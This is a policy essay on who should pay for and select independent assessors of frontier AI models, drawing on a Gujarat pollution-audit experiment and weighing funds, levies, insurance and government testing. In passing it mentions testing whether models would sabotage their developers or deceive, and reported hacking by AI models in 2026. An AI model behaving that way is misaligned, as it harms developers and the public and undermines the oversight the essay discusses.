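### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, flat pay from a pool, a higher fee and rechecks all began together at the same plants, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

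The bonus for accuracy started later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend at other plants. Something else could have changed then, but the timing suggests that the bonus helped.

Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, so polluters still pay their auditors but no longer choose them. The regulator had also approved rechecks by academic auditors, but had not introduced them by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason. Two other states studied the system and didn't adopt it. The 80% cut in false reports came under the experiment's full set of rules, and nobody has shown that the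 version Gujarat uses achieves as much.

An AI regulator could copy the rechecks by having a second team repeat a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model. Paying for accuracy would be harder because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer, whereas both teams in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. A bonus for agreement could lead assessors to guess what the second team will conclude.

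Random assignment also works best with many candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception. But assignment would help even with one candidate, because the developer couldn't refuse or dismiss that assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would suit AI companies too.

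### A fund, a levy or a public office

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer payment | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund, though a developer may refuse access |
| Levy | Regulator | Developers, by law | Regulator |
| Public assignment | Public office | Developer, at a set fee | Public office |
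| Competing IVOs | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer, by switching to another IVO |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, or the developer by changing insurers |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Government |

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed the pooled fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, then about $10 million to $50 million. If an audit at the second assurance level (AAL-2) costs $1 million, the smallest contribution would pay for ten. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. The non-profit would rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

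Under this plan, an assessor would no longer need to please any one developer, but the fund would have to keep all of them contributing. A developer that disliked a report could stop paying or turn away the next assessor, and one that never joined would still benefit if the fund increased public trust in AI companies.

A compulsory levy would stop developers from withdrawing their money. Brundage and colleagues list levies and pools run by regulators among the options, and think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. But a regulator that controlled both the money and the choice of assessor could come under pressure from a government that wanted quick releases. It could then appoint lenient assessors or give strict ones too little money to do their work. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

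Brundage has since mentioned another possibility, a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Gujarat has had such a rule since 2015. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models.

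Before a public office can assign assessors, someone must decide who is qualified. Schwab (2026), in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, would give this job to an office that New York's RAISE Act created within the state's financial regulator. The Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but doesn't require an independent assessment. Schwab would make assessments compulsory and let developers choose their own assessors only for a transitional period of perhaps 18 months. Under this proposal, confidentiality agreements could not keep findings from the regulator.

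Schwab doesn't explain how the office would match assessors with developers after the transition. If it only published a list of accredited assessors, developers could still pick the most lenient one, as bond issuers can from the EU's register. To prevent that, the office would need something like Gujarat's software. A more serious problem, which Schwab acknowledges, is that the office lacks the expertise to judge assessors. It would have to borrow experts from federal bodies, but there are few of them and those bodies need them too.

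### Licensed competitors

Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance scholar, developed the idea behind licensed IVOs under the name "regulatory markets", and policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules can't keep up. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods.

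After the incidents of summer 2026, supporters had a new argument. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about the hacking by AI models only because the companies had chosen to disclose it, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered it. Freedman runs Fathom, the IVO campaign group. Their argument is a good reason to have somebody inside the company, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose that person.

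But Gujarat's auditors competed on low prices and easy reports, and IVOs could do the same if developers choose among them. A government could keep the licensing system but assign IVOs to developers itself. IVOs would then compete to keep their licences rather than to win developers' business, though they would have less reason to be quick or cheap.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would pay the premium, and the insurer would choose the inspector. If the inspector missed a danger, the insurer could lose money, whereas a lenient IVO would lose only some of its reputation. The insurer could also refuse cover, and the developer would then have to improve to operate legally.

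*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contains the most detailed version of this proposal. Only a few frontier developers would need cover, and only for specified catastrophes, but each policy would need a payout limit of at least $2 billion. Developers could not use a "captive", an insurance company that they own and that covers only them. Trout works for an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. The proposal depends on three assumptions about insurers.

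#### Insurers can price rare catastrophes

Trout finds that insurers price the risk of rare disasters fairly well when they know a danger exists but are unsure how likely it is, as with nuclear accidents. They do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused ruinous losses. Trout adds that governments didn't foresee these events either.

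Frontier AI has dangers of both kinds, and insurers have few past losses to learn from. Cyber insurers had a similar problem because companies kept attacks secret, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Attackers also changed their methods, so the records insurers did have went out of date.

A high premium can protect an insurer that has little idea of the risk. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, or $18 million to $30 million a year on a $300 million policy. Expected claims would be $300,000 a year if the annual chance of a full payout were 1 in 1,000, and $6 million if it were 1 in 50. The insurer would expect a profit either way, so it could sell the policy without knowing which of two developers was twenty times more dangerous.

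Trout answers that a crude price still helps. Insurers could charge developers more for operating at a larger scale, which would discourage reckless expansion, and could refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for insurance, but the public would learn little from the premium about whether one developer is safer than another.

#### Insurers will pay for inspection

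The best precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Advocates also cite the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how it encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security properly, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Competition may be part of the reason. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium and benefit from the work. American Nuclear Insurers avoids this problem because it has a monopoly on some compulsory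 cover. Trout therefore wants a single specialist insurer for frontier AI.

Even a monopoly insurer has little to lose beyond the policy limit. For the earlier developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, a $2 billion limit makes the insurer's expected payout $2 million a year, while the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A $1 million audit would pay for itself for the insurer only if it removed at least half the risk. The insurer might spend somewhat more than this because, as LawAI points out, it has to hold extra capital against volatile losses. Trout also expects that, above a certain level of damage, a higher limit would make little difference to safety work. That seems right for safeguards that help against both small and large disasters, such as securing a model's files, but it is less convincing for dangers that could only be enormous.

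The insurer's losses also depend on the courts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. It proposes strict liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Trout favours this too, because under a negligence rule an insurer can reduce claims by helping its customers look careful. Without strict liability, compulsory insurance could improve developers' paperwork but lead to few inspections.

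#### Insurers won't exclude the risk

In 2026, insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risk. CSIS cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among those that asked to limit their liability. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box".

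Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Trout's $2 billion policy would be more than six times OpenAI's cover, and Trout expects that insurers won't offer policies much above $500 million.

Most of the 2026 exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and no law required the insurers to keep covering them. A law could forbid exclusions for specified catastrophes. Insurers might then refuse to sell any policy, which would halt frontier development, an outcome Trout doesn't want. Insurers offered enough cover for nuclear power and terrorism only after governments intervened.

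Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers failed to form one, the state could force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint association. A mutual would partly restore the conflict of interest, because the developers being inspected would own the inspector. But each developer would bear part of the others' losses and so have good reason to want them inspected properly, though all of them would also share an interest in keeping standards cheap to meet.

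CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the largest losses, which would make private insurers more willing to cover the rest. But insurers would have less to lose from a catastrophe, and Trout warns that a badly designed guarantee could encourage recklessness. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high yield to accept the risk of a disaster. That could supply capital, but scattered bondholders could inspect a developer no more easily than green bond buyers can inspect a wind farm.

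CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, because insurers can't see whether a customer's safety controls exist. On this view, insurers would still need assessors, and would be customers who want accurate reports. The arrangement works only if the insurer chooses the IVO. If the developer chooses it and forwards the certificate, the insurer is in much the same position as an investor reading a second-party opinion.

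### Testing by the government itself

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with public examiners. Under its August proposal (ARI 2026), the federal government would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices, checking whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Public examiners would have legal powers, so they wouldn't depend on the developer to pay them or invite them back.

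The Committee for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, objects to requiring government review before release. It compares this to drug approval, which it calls expensive, slow and centralised. A delay of several months would be serious in an industry that replaces its models every several months. But the objection applies more to making developers wait for permission than to testing. Examiners could work inside a company throughout the year and report problems without approving every release.

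Staffing is a more basic problem. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had far less. A government may also be a poor judge of a company if its own army or intelligence services want to use the company's models. Private assessors could then offer a second opinion, provided the government didn't choose them all.

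### The case for letting developers pay

Every alternative that takes the choice away from developers by law needs a legislature, and most also need a new institution. Developers can already hire assessors and pay to train more, as Anthropic and Accenture have promised to do. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff for frontier AI assessment, and a fund that took over the payments wouldn't immediately increase the number of experts.

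Letting developers choose their assessors is also faster. Assessors often get only days or weeks with a model, and could lose much of that time while a public office found someone suitable. The office could avoid this by assigning assessors a year or more in advance. Developers may also show more to people they have chosen. An assessor who arrives under a court order may get only what the law requires, while one the developer trusts may hear about a problem the law didn't anticipate. But companies show their accounts to financial auditors because they must, and nobody suggests making those audits optional to encourage openness.

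Some evidence suggests that a client who pays can still value honesty. Duflo and colleagues report signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat. They think reputation should work better in markets with few auditors, and frontier AI is such a market. But they add that reputation hasn't been enough in the United States without regulation.

People who accept developer payment for now still want conditions on it. Brundage and his colleagues recommend disclosure rules, standard terms and cooling-off periods. He is most confident that an explicit policy on payment is better than drifting into dependence on developers' money. Anthropic's own definition of independence rules out financial dependence, but its payments to Accenture show that this still leaves considerable room for developer payment.

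Gujarat's old system had strict rules for auditors and still produced false reports, which is a warning about such conditions. One important difference is that nobody has accused AI assessors of selling reports for less than the cost of the tests. But when rotation forced plants in Gujarat to change auditors, they could always find another, and they knew hardly anyone would check the new auditor's numbers.
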